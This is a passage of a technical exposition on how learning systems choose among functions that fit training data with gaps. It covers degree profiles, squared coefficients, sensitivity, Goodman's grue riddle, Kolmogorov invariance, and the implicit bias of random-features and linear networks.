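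Abbe and colleagues use a finer measure, the *degree profile*, which lists the sum of a function's squared coefficients at each degree, from the highest degree down. The majority vote of three voters has the profile (¼, 0, ¾, 0). Of two profiles, the smaller is the one with the smaller entry at the first place where they differ. When voters 1 and 2 never both vote no, the degree-2 substitute for majority has the profile (0, ½, 3/2, 0). This is smaller than majority's profile because 0 is less than ¼, even though the substitute's squared coefficients add up to 2 and majority's only to 1. The *minimum-profile fit* is the interpolator with the smallest profile. It is also a minimum-degree fit, since any function of higher degree has a nonzero entry earlier in the list.

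Readers of the literature need some care here, because "min-degree interpolator" has two meanings. Abbe and colleagues mean the minimum-profile fit. Pushkin and colleagues mean any fit of the lowest degree, and mention the smallest profile in a footnote as one way to define "the simplest" of them. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) defines the term as the lowest-degree function that agrees with the target on the seen region, and for one of its own tasks that definition does not determine a function. The task comes from Abbe and colleagues. Fifteen binary variables sit in a ring, and the target is the sum of the 15 products of three neighbours, x₀x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Training leaves out the inputs on which x₀, x₁ and x₂ are all −1, which gives the rule

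x₀x₁x₂ = x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₀ − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + 1.

The rule removes one of the 15 cubic products, so the degree is 3 with or without the rule, and the target is already a minimum-degree fit. The rewritten function is simpler than the target only by its profile, whose top entry is 14 instead of 15.

### Why only one fit has the smallest profile

Abbe and colleagues prove in one line that the minimum-profile fit is unique. Suppose that g and h are two different fits with the same profile. Their average, (g + h)/2, is also a fit, because both functions equal the target on every seen input. If some product has coefficient p in g and q in h, its coefficient in the average is (p + q)/2, and

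((p + q)/2)² = (p² + q²)/2 − ((p − q)/2)².

Summing this equation over all products of one degree gives the average's profile entry at that degree. The first term on the right sums to the entry that g and h share, and the second subtracts an amount that is zero only if g and h have identical coefficients at that degree. Since g and h are different functions, their coefficients differ at some degree. At the highest such degree the average has a smaller entry than they do, and above it the entries are equal. The average therefore has a smaller profile, so neither g nor h has the smallest one.

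A smallest profile also exists, and we can construct it one degree at a time. We first minimise the sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree over all fits. This is a least-squares problem, so it has a solution, and by the averaging argument all solutions share the same coefficients at that degree. We then hold those coefficients fixed and repeat the step one degree lower, continuing until every coefficient is determined.

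The proof requires only a list of building blocks, sorted by degree, that gives each function exactly one expansion, so it doesn't depend on the variables being binary. For real variables, Pushkin and colleagues use *Hermite polynomials*. The first three in one variable are 1, x and H₂(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, and those in several variables are products of the one-variable polynomials. If the inputs follow the standard bell curve, each polynomial has an average square of 1 and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. Walsh products have the same two properties over binary inputs.

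In this basis x² = √2·H₂(x) + 1, so the target x₂² + x₂ + 1 becomes

√2·H₂(x₂) + x₂ + 2,

with the profile (2, 1, 4). For the general fit with the numbers a, b and c, the entry at degree 2 is 2 + 2b² + c². It is smallest when b and c are both zero. The entry at degree 1 is then 1 + a², which requires a = 0. The only fit left is the target, and x₁ has dropped out. Plain powers of the variables lead to the same answer in this case. When Pushkin and colleagues trained a model on the problem, however, it reached a minimum-degree fit that does depend on x₁, so a learner that favours low degree need not favour a small profile.

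### Squared coefficients and average sensitivity

The entries of the profile add up to the *sum of squared coefficients*, and the averaging argument shows that its minimum is unique too. For binary variables, this sum equals the average squared output over all inputs. The outputs on the seen region are fixed, so the sum is smallest when the output is 0 on every unseen input. For the constant target 1 with x₁ frozen at 1, the result is ½ + ½x₁. The minimising fit depends on the frozen variable unless the target is zero throughout training. It also differs from the minimum-norm solution, which minimises the sum of squares of a model's parameters, unless those parameters are the coefficients themselves.

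*Average sensitivity* is the sum of the influences of all the variables. Each squared coefficient counts towards the influence of every variable in its product, so the sum multiplies it by the degree of that product. For a function with outputs +1 and −1, average sensitivity is the average number of variables that would change the output if flipped one at a time. Majority has an average sensitivity of 3/2. Again, only one fit attains the minimum. If two different fits attained it, their average would be a fit with lower sensitivity, because two fits that agree on the seen inputs cannot differ by a nonzero constant.

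Squared coefficients, average sensitivity and the degree profile differ in how heavily they penalise degree. In the tied triple, where x₀x₁x₂ = 1, the product x₁x₂ can stand in for x₀, and only the sum of their two coefficients affects the training data. Suppose a criterion multiplies squared coefficients by w₁ at degree 1 and by w₂ at degree 2. The cheapest way to divide the total then puts the fraction

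w₁/(w₁ + w₂)

on the product. That is a half for the sum of squared coefficients, where both weights are 1, and a third for average sensitivity, where they are 1 and 2. With weights of 1 and 100 it is about 1%, and the profile is the limit in which the product gets nothing. When a trained model leaves weight on a term that a lower-degree term could replace, Abbe and colleagues call it *leakage*.

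### The number of variables

Minimizing the number of variables does not always single out one fit. Different sets of variables may tie for the smallest size, as Simovici and colleagues found in their table, or many fits may use the same smallest set. In the majority example with the missing pair, every fit needs all three voters, and the fits that use only those three form a two-parameter family.

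The averaging argument fails here because an average can use more variables than either of the functions being averaged. Suppose xᵢ and xⱼ always have the same value and the target is xᵢ + xⱼ. The fits 2xᵢ and 2xⱼ each use one variable, but their average, xᵢ + xⱼ, uses two. The average is still simpler by the profile, because its squared coefficients sum to 2, while those of 2xᵢ sum to 4.

Symmetry forces this preference. The training data and the profile are both symmetric in xᵢ and xⱼ, and if a symmetric criterion has a single winner, swapping the two variables must leave that winner unchanged. The swap leaves xᵢ + xⱼ unchanged but turns 2xᵢ into 2xⱼ. The training data are the same whether the target is 2xᵢ or xᵢ + xⱼ. If it is 2xᵢ, the profile selects a fit that includes xⱼ, which the target does not depend on, and at xᵢ = 1, xⱼ = −1 the fit gives 0 where the target is 2. If the target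 is xᵢ + xⱼ, choosing the fit with the fewest variables drops one that the target uses.

### Four cases compared

The table applies five criteria to four cases. In the tied triple, T is the target x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀ and L is the degree-1 fit x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁. The variables are binary in the first three cases. In the fourth, the variables are real, the candidates are the degree-2 polynomials in x₁ and x₂, and the coefficients are in the Hermite basis.

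| Criterion | Target 1, x₁ frozen at 1 | Target xᵢ + xⱼ, with xᵢ = xⱼ | Tied triple, target T | Target x₂² + x₂ + 1, x₁ frozen at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest degree | 1 | any αxᵢ + (2 − α)xⱼ | L | target + (x₁ − 1)(any linear function) |
| Smallest degree profile | 1 | xᵢ + xⱼ | L | the target |
| Fewest variables | 1 | 2xᵢ or 2xⱼ | three fits, with two variables each | the target |
| Smallest sum of squared coefficients | ½ + ½x₁ | xᵢ + xⱼ | ½T + ½L | x₂² + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ + x₁ |
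| Lowest average sensitivity | 1 | xᵢ + xⱼ | ⅓T + ⅔L | x₂² + ⅔x₂ + ⅓x₁x₂ + 1 |

None of the five returns the target in the tied triple. The three-way tie arises because the four seen patterns of x₀, x₁ and x₂ have four different outputs, which any two of the three variables can distinguish but one binary variable cannot. The fit on x₀ and x₁, for example, is x₀x₁ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁.

In the last column, the sum of squares has a minimum only because the degree is limited. Without that limit, polynomials of higher and higher degree could match the target at x₁ = 1 while their average square over the full space shrinks towards zero.

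### Description length and share of parameter space

Two further criteria are missing from the table because whether they single out one fit depends on details that the four cases leave open. The *description length* of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it in a fixed programming language. Program lengths are whole numbers, so some fit has the shortest description, but several may tie. Description length and degree can also favor different fits. In the ring example, the rule for rewriting turns one product, x₀x₁x₂, into a sum of seven terms, so the target is shorter than the minimum-profile fit when both are written as sums of products. Abbe and colleagues suggest that description length may often suit reasoning tasks better than the profile.

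The other criterion is how much of a model's parameter space expresses each function. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues study networks drawn at random from all those that classify the training set perfectly. They prove that such a network typically generalises well if the labels agree with some narrow "teacher" network. A function that needs few of the parameters leaves the others free to vary, so many settings express it. The number of examples required therefore grows roughly with the size of the teacher rather than the size of the network drawn. *How abundant are good interpolators?* describes the full range of performance among parameter settings with zero training error, including those that no training algorithm would select. It identifies the typical performance as the peak of a function that measures how common each level of performance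 is.

Whether this criterion has a single winner, and which one, depends on how the model is written. Suppose the model is b + w·x₁, with x₁ fixed at 1 and a constant target of 1. If b and w are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the draws for which b + w is very close to 1 are densest where b² + w² is smallest, at b = w = ½. The favoured fit is therefore ½ + ½x₁, the same as for the sum of squares. The model b + u·v·x₁ can express exactly the same functions, but if its three parameters are drawn in the same way, the favoured fit is the constant 1. This is because a product is close to zero whenever either factor is, so the density of u·v rises without limit at zero.

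### The objection from language

The simplicity of other hypotheses, not just functions, also depends on how they are written. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this into an objection to simplicity itself, which *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents as follows. Every emerald examined so far has been green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are green before January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards. The second seems needlessly complicated in English, but another language could have the word "grue" for "green before 2030 and blue afterwards", "bleen" for the reverse, and no words for green and blue. Its speakers would express the second hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue" and would have to mention the date to express the first.

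Goodman's riddle is the smallest case of a frozen variable. Let t be 1 before 2030 and −1 afterwards, and record green as 1 and blue as −1. All the evidence has t = 1. The green hypothesis is "colour = 1" and the grue hypothesis is "colour = t". A speaker of the grue language records colour times t instead, so the green hypothesis becomes t and the grue hypothesis becomes 1. The green hypothesis is simpler in the first record and the grue hypothesis is simpler in the second, whether simplicity is measured by degree, degree profile, number of variables or average sensitivity.

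The sum of squared coefficients selects the same fit, ½ + ½t, in both languages, and that fit predicts 0, neither green nor blue, from 2030 on. Any criterion that always selects a single fit and is immune to every relabelling of this kind must also predict 0 on every unseen input. Suppose the selected fit gave a value v on some unseen input. Reversing the sign of the output on that input alone leaves the training data unchanged. An immune criterion would therefore have to rank the fit with −v there equally high, and since only one fit is selected, v must be 0.

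Recoding the inputs can also change which fit is selected. In the tied triple with target x₀x₁, the minimum-profile fit is x₂. Replacing x₀ with y = x₀x₁, while keeping x₁ and x₂, loses no information, since x₀ = y·x₁. But the target is now y, the constraint is y = x₂, and the minimum-profile fit is ½y + ½x₂. With real variables, the units also matter. If the inputs contain the same length in metres and in centimetres, the minimum-profile fit for a target proportional to that length relies almost entirely on the centimetre input, which needs a much smaller coefficient.

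*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about equations, which may be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. It concludes that a preference for simple hypotheses reflects background knowledge and choices of representation. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* goes further, drawing on the philosopher Mario Bunge to argue that even if the world is simple, there is no reason its simplicity should match short expressions in an arbitrary language.

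### Replies to the objection

The best-known reply concerns *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Anyone with a program in language Q can run it in language P by first writing an interpreter for Q. The complexity of an object in P is therefore at most its complexity in Q plus the length of the interpreter, and the same holds in reverse. So there is a constant c, the same for all objects x, with

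|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c.

This is the *invariance theorem*. It holds for ordinary programming languages, but not for every machine that can simulate all others. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine whose programs must be written as long strings of tally marks.

How much the theorem helps depends on the size of the constant. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be almost independent of the language. But the descriptions of the functions 1 and x₁ differ by only a few symbols, so a constant of hundreds of bits is large enough to reverse their order. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that the difference between a single object's complexities on two machines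 can take any value if one can choose the machines after the object is given.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a language rigged to encode a favoured hypothesis as the single digit 0 and give all its rivals extremely long descriptions. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), translating the program into assembly code exposes this kind of rigging, because the hidden definition then appears at full length. That works only if everyone accepts the assembly language as neutral. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) points out that choosing the simplest reference machine is circular, because it already requires a measure of simplicity.

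*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) argues instead that data will eventually correct a bad choice of language, because Bayesian updating overrides the differences between languages after finitely many steps. This holds only when the hypotheses predict different observations. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. Two fits assign the same probability to everything in the seen region, so that ratio is always 1. Examining more emeralds before 2030 therefore doesn't change the odds between green and grue, which stay where the choice of language set them.

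*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* treats grue as a "small-n effect". An awkward vocabulary lengthens descriptions by some factor or constant, which matters less as learning problems grow and call for longer hypotheses. A language that lacks some means of expression altogether is an exception, because it can make descriptions exponentially longer. The argument is sound for the growth of description lengths, but it allows that vocabulary could still matter for predicting the colour of emeralds. Vocabulary could also matter when a variable is frozen, since two fits can differ by a single factor of x₁ no matter how many other variables the problem has. That leaves the paper's more modest defence, that green fits the structure of the world and grue does not, which is a fact about the world that no analysis of language will explain. In practice, this means relying on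 people who know the subject to choose its variables well.

Statistical learning theory has a notion of simplicity that does not depend on a choice of language, but it applies to classes of functions rather than individual ones. The *capacity* of a class measures how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite, then with enough examples the training error of every function in the class is probably close to its true error, and the guarantee is stronger for smaller capacities. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that no such theorem supports preferring simple individual functions among those that fit perfectly. In their view, an appeal to simplicity then replaces the theorem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) allows a loose connection between the simplicity of functions and that of classes.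 Under most measures, there are more complex functions than simple ones, so the class of all functions at a given level of complexity is normally larger at higher levels.

Even the theorems about classes give no guarantee outside the seen region, because they assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. For example, the class that contains only the functions 1 and x₁ has a tiny capacity. If x₁ is frozen at 1, the theorems correctly guarantee that both functions will do well on new inputs with x₁ = 1, but this guarantee does not extend to x₁ = −1.

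Sterkenburg reaches a similar verdict on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that weights hypotheses by the lengths of their programs. The proof that the method is reliable rests on *dominance* rather than on simplicity. Dominance means that, for each hypothesis in its class, the method gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives them. The same predictors can be defined without program lengths, so it is unclear what simplicity contributes. Many people nonetheless take the method's success as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple hypotheses.

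### Effective degree along paths between data points

For a network that takes in photographs, nobody can compute a full expansion, because the number of possible products is far too large. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure degree along lines instead. They pick two inputs from the data, move in a straight line from one to the other, and record the network's output at points along the way. Then they fit a polynomial in one variable to these outputs. If t runs from −1 to 1 along the path, the building blocks are the Chebyshev polynomials 1, t, 2t² − 1 and so on, with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ up to some maximum degree K. The *effective degree* of the path is

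|c₁| + 2|c₂| + 3|c₃| + … + K|c_K|,

and the score of the network is the average over many pairs of inputs. A normalised version divides by the sum of all the |cₖ|.

The product x₁x₂ and its degree-1 substitute x₁ + x₂ − 1 agree on binary inputs unless both variables are −1. On the path from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), the inputs are (t, −t). The product equals −t² there, or −½ − ½(2t² − 1), so its effective degree is 1. The substitute equals −1 everywhere on the path, so its effective degree is 0. Effective degree distinguishes these two fits, even though they agree at both ends, because the path passes through non-binary points.

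Zhang and colleagues prove that straight paths preserve the ordering by ordinary degree. If the inputs have a density on an open region of the full input space, a polynomial restricted to a random path keeps its degree with probability 1. The support for effective degree itself is experimental. They trained small networks, built from squaring operations, on polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 5, and the scores were 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92. Doubling the outputs roughly doubled the scores but left the normalised scores almost unchanged.

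Zhang and colleagues compared effective degree with the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, on real data. For an image classifier trained in 27 configurations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, effective degree correlated more strongly with the gap than did the size of the parameters or two measures of sharpness (how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change). For models fine-tuned on the larger ImageNet collection, the correlation was positive for effective degree and negative for both sharpness measures. The correlations reported for effective degree are somewhat inflated because they are the best over several versions of the score, though the sharpness measures were also reported at their best settings. Zhang and colleagues also tracked effective degree during *grokking*, when a network memorises its training examples and only much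 later starts to get new ones right. It rose during memorisation, peaked near the transition and then fell.

Effective degree can also serve as a penalty during training. With this penalty, a small image Transformer improved from 87.8% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10, and one on ImageNet improved from 71.4% to 72.8%. Two fine-tuned image models gained 1.3 and 1.6 points on average over five test sets that differ from their training data. Gains on three language tasks were between 0.1 and 0.9 points, which is within the variation between runs. Replacing the Chebyshev polynomials with another standard family made little difference, so on this point the measure depends less on the choice of representation than the sum of squares does. The choice of paths mattered much more. The gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared when the paths ran between images of random noise.

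When the data have a gap, keeping the paths close to the data can prevent the penalty from separating the fits. A straight path between two inputs that satisfy x₁ = 1, or two that satisfy xᵢ = xⱼ, satisfies the same constraint all the way along. If the variables are real and training covers every input that satisfies the constraint, all fits agree along the whole path, so they have the same effective degree and the same penalty. With binary variables, the path leaves the data between its ends, and the penalty can still differ between some fits. For a tied pair, xᵢxⱼ equals the constant 1 on all the training data, but on the path from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) it becomes t², which has an effective degree of 1, while the constant has 0. The theorem on ordering applies in neither case, since the data have no density on the full input space.

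Zhang and colleagues include a related failure case. They joined pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to determine the label. Networks trained with and without the penalty both scored above 99.8%. Accuracy fell to 48% for both networks when they randomised the digits, but did not change when they randomised the vehicles.

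## How training reaches a low-degree fit on binary inputs

Ordinary training uses none of these simplicity criteria and only lowers the error on the training data. Gradient descent still ends at one particular fit, which depends on how the model computes its output from its parameters and on where the parameters start. A learner's tendency to reach some fits rather than others with the same training error is its *implicit bias*. For a few simple models, this bias can be derived by hand. One of them puts half of a constant on a frozen variable, and others put almost none of it there.

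### A single linear layer

A linear layer computes b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, with one weight for each of d variables and an intercept b. For squared error, the derivative with respect to b is twice the difference between the output and the label, and the derivative with respect to w₁ is that number times x₁. If x₁ is 1 in every training example, the two derivatives are always equal, so each step of gradient descent changes b and w₁ by the same amount.

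Suppose the target is the constant 1 and all parameters start at zero. Then b and w₁ rise together until they add up to 1, and the learned function is ½ + ½x₁. This function depends on the frozen variable, and it is the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. From any other start, training preserves the initial difference between b and w₁, so if b starts at 0.3 and w₁ at −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3.

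Abbe and colleagues' 2022 paper works out the general linear case. If the target has constant term c₀ and the frozen variable xₖ has coefficient cₖ, a linear layer that starts at zero learns (c₀ + cₖ)/2 for both the intercept and the weight on xₖ, and it learns all the other coefficients correctly. The squared error on unseen inputs is then (cₖ − c₀)². For the target 2 + 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ frozen at 1, the layer learns 2.5 + 2.5x₁ + x₂, which is too high by 1 when x₁ = −1. A model that drops x₁ is too high by 6. Random starting values with variance σ² add 2σ² to the squared error on average.

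The same paper proves that when c₀ + cₖ = 0, the error of linear regression matches the influence of the frozen variable, as one would expect if the learner dropped that variable. Under this assumption, there is no constant to divide between the two parameters, and a layer that starts at zero leaves both at zero. The match therefore isn't evidence that a single layer prefers low degree.

### Why training from zero gives the minimum-norm solution

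The equal split is an instance of a general rule. In a model that is linear in its parameters, gradient descent from zero reaches the *minimum-norm solution*, the parameters with the smallest sum of squares among all that fit the data. To prove this, we write each training input as a list of numbers, with an extra 1 for the intercept. The gradient of the squared error is a weighted sum of these lists, so parameters that start at zero remain a weighted sum of them throughout training.

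Let p be the fit that training reaches and q any other setting that fits. They give the same output on every training input, so q − p is perpendicular to all the training inputs and hence to p. By Pythagoras,

‖q‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q − p‖²,

where ‖q‖² is the sum of the squares of q. So q has a larger sum than p. *Fit without fear* (2021) gives essentially this argument and notes that it also covers stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time.

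Training never moves the parameters along unseen directions, which are those perpendicular to every training input, so the parameters keep their initial components in these directions. In the smallest case, with intercept b and weight w₁, the only training input is (1, 1) and the unseen direction is (1, −1), so the difference between b and w₁ does not change. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes how these initial components harm predictions on new data in linear networks. With its algorithm, which shrinks the weights in the unseen directions, the test error no longer depended on the spread of the initial weights.

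*Weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, has a similar effect. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains a model with three weights on a single example, in which all three inputs are 1 and the label is 3. The weights that give zero error form the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3. Plain gradient descent adds the same amount to each weight, so from (2, 0, −2) it would end at (3, 1, −1). With weight decay, the model first reached the plane from every starting point and then moved along it towards (1, 1, 1), the point on the plane with the smallest norm. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), if the penalty is a small number λ times the sum of the squared weights, gradient descent ends within a distance of order λ from the minimum-norm solution, wherever it starts.

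This removes the influence of the starting point, but the fit still depends on x₁ because the minimum-norm solution is still b = w₁ = ½. However, people who fit regressions often leave the intercept out of the penalty. The penalty is then just w₁², which is smallest at w₁ = 0, so the fit no longer depends on the frozen variable.

### The random features model

The minimum-norm rule concerns parameters, and a different model can attach different parameters to the same functions. In a *random features model*, the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. With N features, the model is

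f(x) = (1/√N) · [a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)].

Here σ is the *activation*, a fixed nonlinear function of one number, and each wᵢ is now a list of d weights. These weights and the intercepts bᵢ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each term σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) is a *feature*. The output weights a₁, …, a_N start at zero, and the model is linear in them, so gradient descent reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights.

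Abbe and colleagues proved in 2024 that this fit approaches the minimum-profile fit as the number of variables d grows, if the target and the constraint involve only a fixed number of variables, there are enough features, and the activation is suitable. The proof converts the sum of squares of the output weights into a penalty for each Walsh product.

Each feature is a function of x, so it has its own Walsh expansion. For the activation σ(z) = (1 + z)² with z = w·x + b, the coefficient of xᵢ in the feature is 2wᵢ(1 + b), and that of xᵢxⱼ is 2wᵢwⱼ. Averaged over the random weights, the square of the first coefficient is about 4/d, and the square of the second is exactly 4/d². Each additional variable in a product brings in another small random weight, which contributes another factor of 1/d to the average square.

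For other activations, a counting argument shows that the strength of products of k variables is at most of order 1/dᵏ. The squared coefficients of a feature add up to its average squared output, which stays bounded as d grows. By symmetry, all products of k variables have the same average squared coefficient, and these averages can't add up to more than the bounded total. The number of such products grows like dᵏ. With 15 variables, for example, there are 15 products of one variable, 105 of two and 455 of three. An activation is suitable if the strength is also at least of order 1/dᵏ.

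*An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) introduced this kind of average squared correlation between a function and the neurons of an untrained network to study whether a network can learn a target at all. It argues that if the correlation is negligible at the start, gradient descent will not find the target in a reasonable time. In the random features model, the same quantity determines which of several fits needs the smallest weights.

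The coefficients of two different products are uncorrelated across features. At least one variable, say xᵢ, occurs in only one of the two products. Flipping the sign of its random weight flips the sign of that product's coefficient and leaves the other coefficient unchanged. Both signs are equally likely, so the average of one coefficient times the other is zero. This step relies on binary inputs. Pushkin and colleagues point out that different terms generally interact for other inputs.

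**Price.** Suppose the model needs coefficient c on some product whose average squared strength is s. Let φᵢ be the coefficient of that product in feature i, and set each output weight to

aᵢ = cφᵢ / (s√N).

The features then add up to a coefficient of c on the chosen product, because the average of φᵢ² is s. Their contributions to all other products cancel, because the coefficients are uncorrelated. The sum of the squares of these output weights is c²/s. As N grows, this becomes the smallest sum of squares that can produce the coefficient, and the smallest sum for a whole function is the total over its products. Since s is of order 1/dᵏ, a product of k variables requires a sum of squares of about dᵏ times the square of its coefficient. Abbe and colleagues also conclude that, however training goes, any output weights that give a fixed coefficient to a product of k variables must have a sum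 of squares of at least order dᵏ.

Among all fits, training reaches the one with the lowest total penalty. This fit contains only variables that the target or the constraint involves. If a fit contains any other variable, averaging the fit over that variable's two values gives another fit, since the labels on the seen region don't depend on it. The average has a lower penalty because it lacks the terms with that variable and keeps the others. So only fits in the few variables involved need to be compared. The penalty is a weighted sum of the entries of the degree profile, with weights of roughly 1, d, d² and so on. When d is large, an increase in a higher-degree entry outweighs any decrease in lower-degree entries, so the fit with the lowest penalty approaches the one with the smallest profile.

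### The competition in miniature

With x₁ frozen at 1 and the constant target 1, let the learned function be p + q·x₁. A constant costs 1 and a single variable costs about d, so training minimises

p² + d·q², with p + q = 1.

Substituting p = 1 − q and setting the derivative to zero gives −2(1 − q) + 2dq = 0, so q = 1/(d + 1). This is positive for every finite d, so the frozen variable x₁ never drops out completely. With 15 variables the model leaves about 6% of the constant on x₁, and with 40 variables about 2%. For d = 1 the formula gives ½, the same as for the single linear layer, which penalizes the intercept and the weight equally.

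A missing pair makes the low-degree fit more expensive. If x₁ and x₂ are never both −1 and the target is x₁x₂, the substitute x₁ + x₂ − 1 costs 2d + 1 and the product costs d². In general, suppose the target is a product of k variables and training leaves out only the inputs on which all k are −1. The substitute then has 2ᵏ − 1 terms, every one with coefficient 1 or −1. If the price of a product of j variables is exactly dʲ, the substitute costs (d + 1)ᵏ − dᵏ, and the share of the target that stays on the original product is

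1 − (d/(d + 1))ᵏ.

| Size k of the product | d = 3 | d = 15 | d = 40 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen variable) | 25% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 (missing pair) | 44% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 (missing triple) | 58% | 18% | 7% | 3% |

Real activations multiply these penalties by constants, so the percentages are only a guide, but they show how slowly leakage can fade. Leakage is roughly k/d when k is much smaller than d.

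### Testing the assumptions

The formula also indicates why the theorem needs few relevant variables. If the product contains all 15 of 15 variables, 62% of it remains in the fit, and for larger problems of this kind the share tends to 63% instead of zero. This is because the substitute has so many lower-degree terms that their total penalty exceeds that of the product, even though each one's penalty is smaller.

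Adding irrelevant variables changed how Abbe and colleagues' random features model used the relevant ones. They varied the number of variables in the missing-pair problem while keeping the target x₁x₂, and the model's leakage fell as they added variables. In a separate run with 40 variables, they again found less leakage than with 15.

Having few relevant variables is sufficient for the result, but not always necessary. In the ring example, the target involves all 15 variables, but the constraint involves only three. The random features model still learned a function close to the minimum-profile fit, with the coefficient of x₀x₁x₂ near zero.

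The theorem also lets the number of features grow without limit while d stays fixed. To guarantee an exact fit, the proof needs at least one feature for every product that the features can express, which may mean 32,768 features for 15 variables. Abbe and colleagues used 8,192 in their experiments and still found a strong preference for low degree. Because the targets were simple, the model could fit them without being able to fit arbitrary labels.

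The activation matters more. For a constraint and target on P variables, a sufficient condition on the activation is that it is continuous, grows no faster than a polynomial, and has nonzero first P Hermite coefficients. The activation (1 + z)ᵏ meets this condition for P up to k, but z² does not. With z = b + Σwᵢxᵢ, expanding z² gives xᵢ the coefficient 2bwᵢ and xᵢxⱼ the coefficient 2wᵢwⱼ. Since b and the weights have the same variance, single variables and pairs are equally strong, so this activation does not favor either.

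### The ReLU exception

The most common activation in practice, the *ReLU*, equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. It fails the condition as well, at odd degrees from 3 upwards. One can see why by writing it as

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The first half contributes only to the constant and to single variables. If the feature had no intercept, flipping the sign of every input would flip the sign of z and leave |z| unchanged. A product of three, five or any larger odd number of variables changes sign under this flip, so its coefficient in |z| would be zero. The random intercept breaks this symmetry, but it is small, so the squared strength of these products has an additional factor of 1/d. A product of three variables is therefore about as weak as a product of four.

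Abbe and colleagues tested this with 15 variables and the target

x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅,

with x₀ frozen at 1. The minimum-profile fit is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅. A random features model with the activation (1 + z)⁶ learned it. The ReLU model replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂, but it gave x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients, so half of the second term still depended on the frozen variable.

The tie between x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ is exact in the limit of many features, because the random intercept has the same distribution as each weight. The intercept supplies the fourth factor for x₃x₄x₅, as the weight of x₀ does for x₀x₃x₄x₅. The two products are therefore equally hard to fit, and the model splits the coefficient between them just as the linear layer splits the constant. Between three variables and two, however, ReLU strengthens the preference for low degree, since dropping a variable makes the product easier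 to fit by a factor of about d² instead of d.

Apart from this comparison, Abbe and colleagues used ReLU in their random features experiments. The exception does not appear in their three main tasks because those tasks compare degree 2 or degree 3 with lower degrees, and none compares degree 4 with degree 3.

Random networks with more layers can lose almost all preference for low degrees. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) computes the strength of each degree for very wide networks on binary inputs. For a 32-layer network with an S-shaped activation and large random weights, all odd degrees are equally strong and even degrees are absent. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same value and the target is x₃. The minimum-norm fit with these strengths would be ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂x₃, because x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ are equal on the seen region and have the same norm. The paper also proves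 that every fully connected network in this wide limit has a weak simplicity bias, but this example shows that the bias does not guarantee a smaller norm for lower degrees.

The theorem also does not directly cover ordinary networks, which train all their layers. Random features approximate a network in the *lazy regime*, where the network is so wide that its inner layers hardly change. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about this regime may explain why training converges without explaining how a network learns its features. In the run with 40 variables, the extra variables reduced the leakage of the random features model but made no difference to three models that train their inner layers. Those models can learn which variables matter, so a penalty that depends on the total number of variables does not explain their behavior well.

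### Linear networks with several layers

Linear networks, which have no activation between their layers, can be analyzed even when their inner layers change during training. They can express only linear functions, so the only freedom a frozen variable leaves is how the network divides a constant between the intercept and that variable's weight. A single-layer network divides it equally. With two or more layers, the split depends on the size of the starting weights.

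The easiest case is a *diagonal* network, in which each variable has its own separate chain of weights. With two layers and one frozen variable, the model is b + u·v·x₁. Let r be the constant the model still has to learn. Gradient descent in very small steps changes b at the rate r, u at the rate r·v and v at the rate r·u. If u and v are small, b changes much faster than either.

When u and v both start at s and b starts at zero, there is a formula for the whole course of training. For each small increase in b, u grows by that amount times its own size, so u = s·eᵇ. The weight on the frozen variable is therefore s²e²ᵇ, and training stops when

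b + s²e²ᵇ = constant to be learned.

When the constant is 1, starting with s = 0.5 leaves a weight of 0.58 on x₁. The remaining weight is 0.065 with s = 0.1 and 0.0007 with s = 0.01. If u and v start with opposite signs, their product shrinks towards zero instead.

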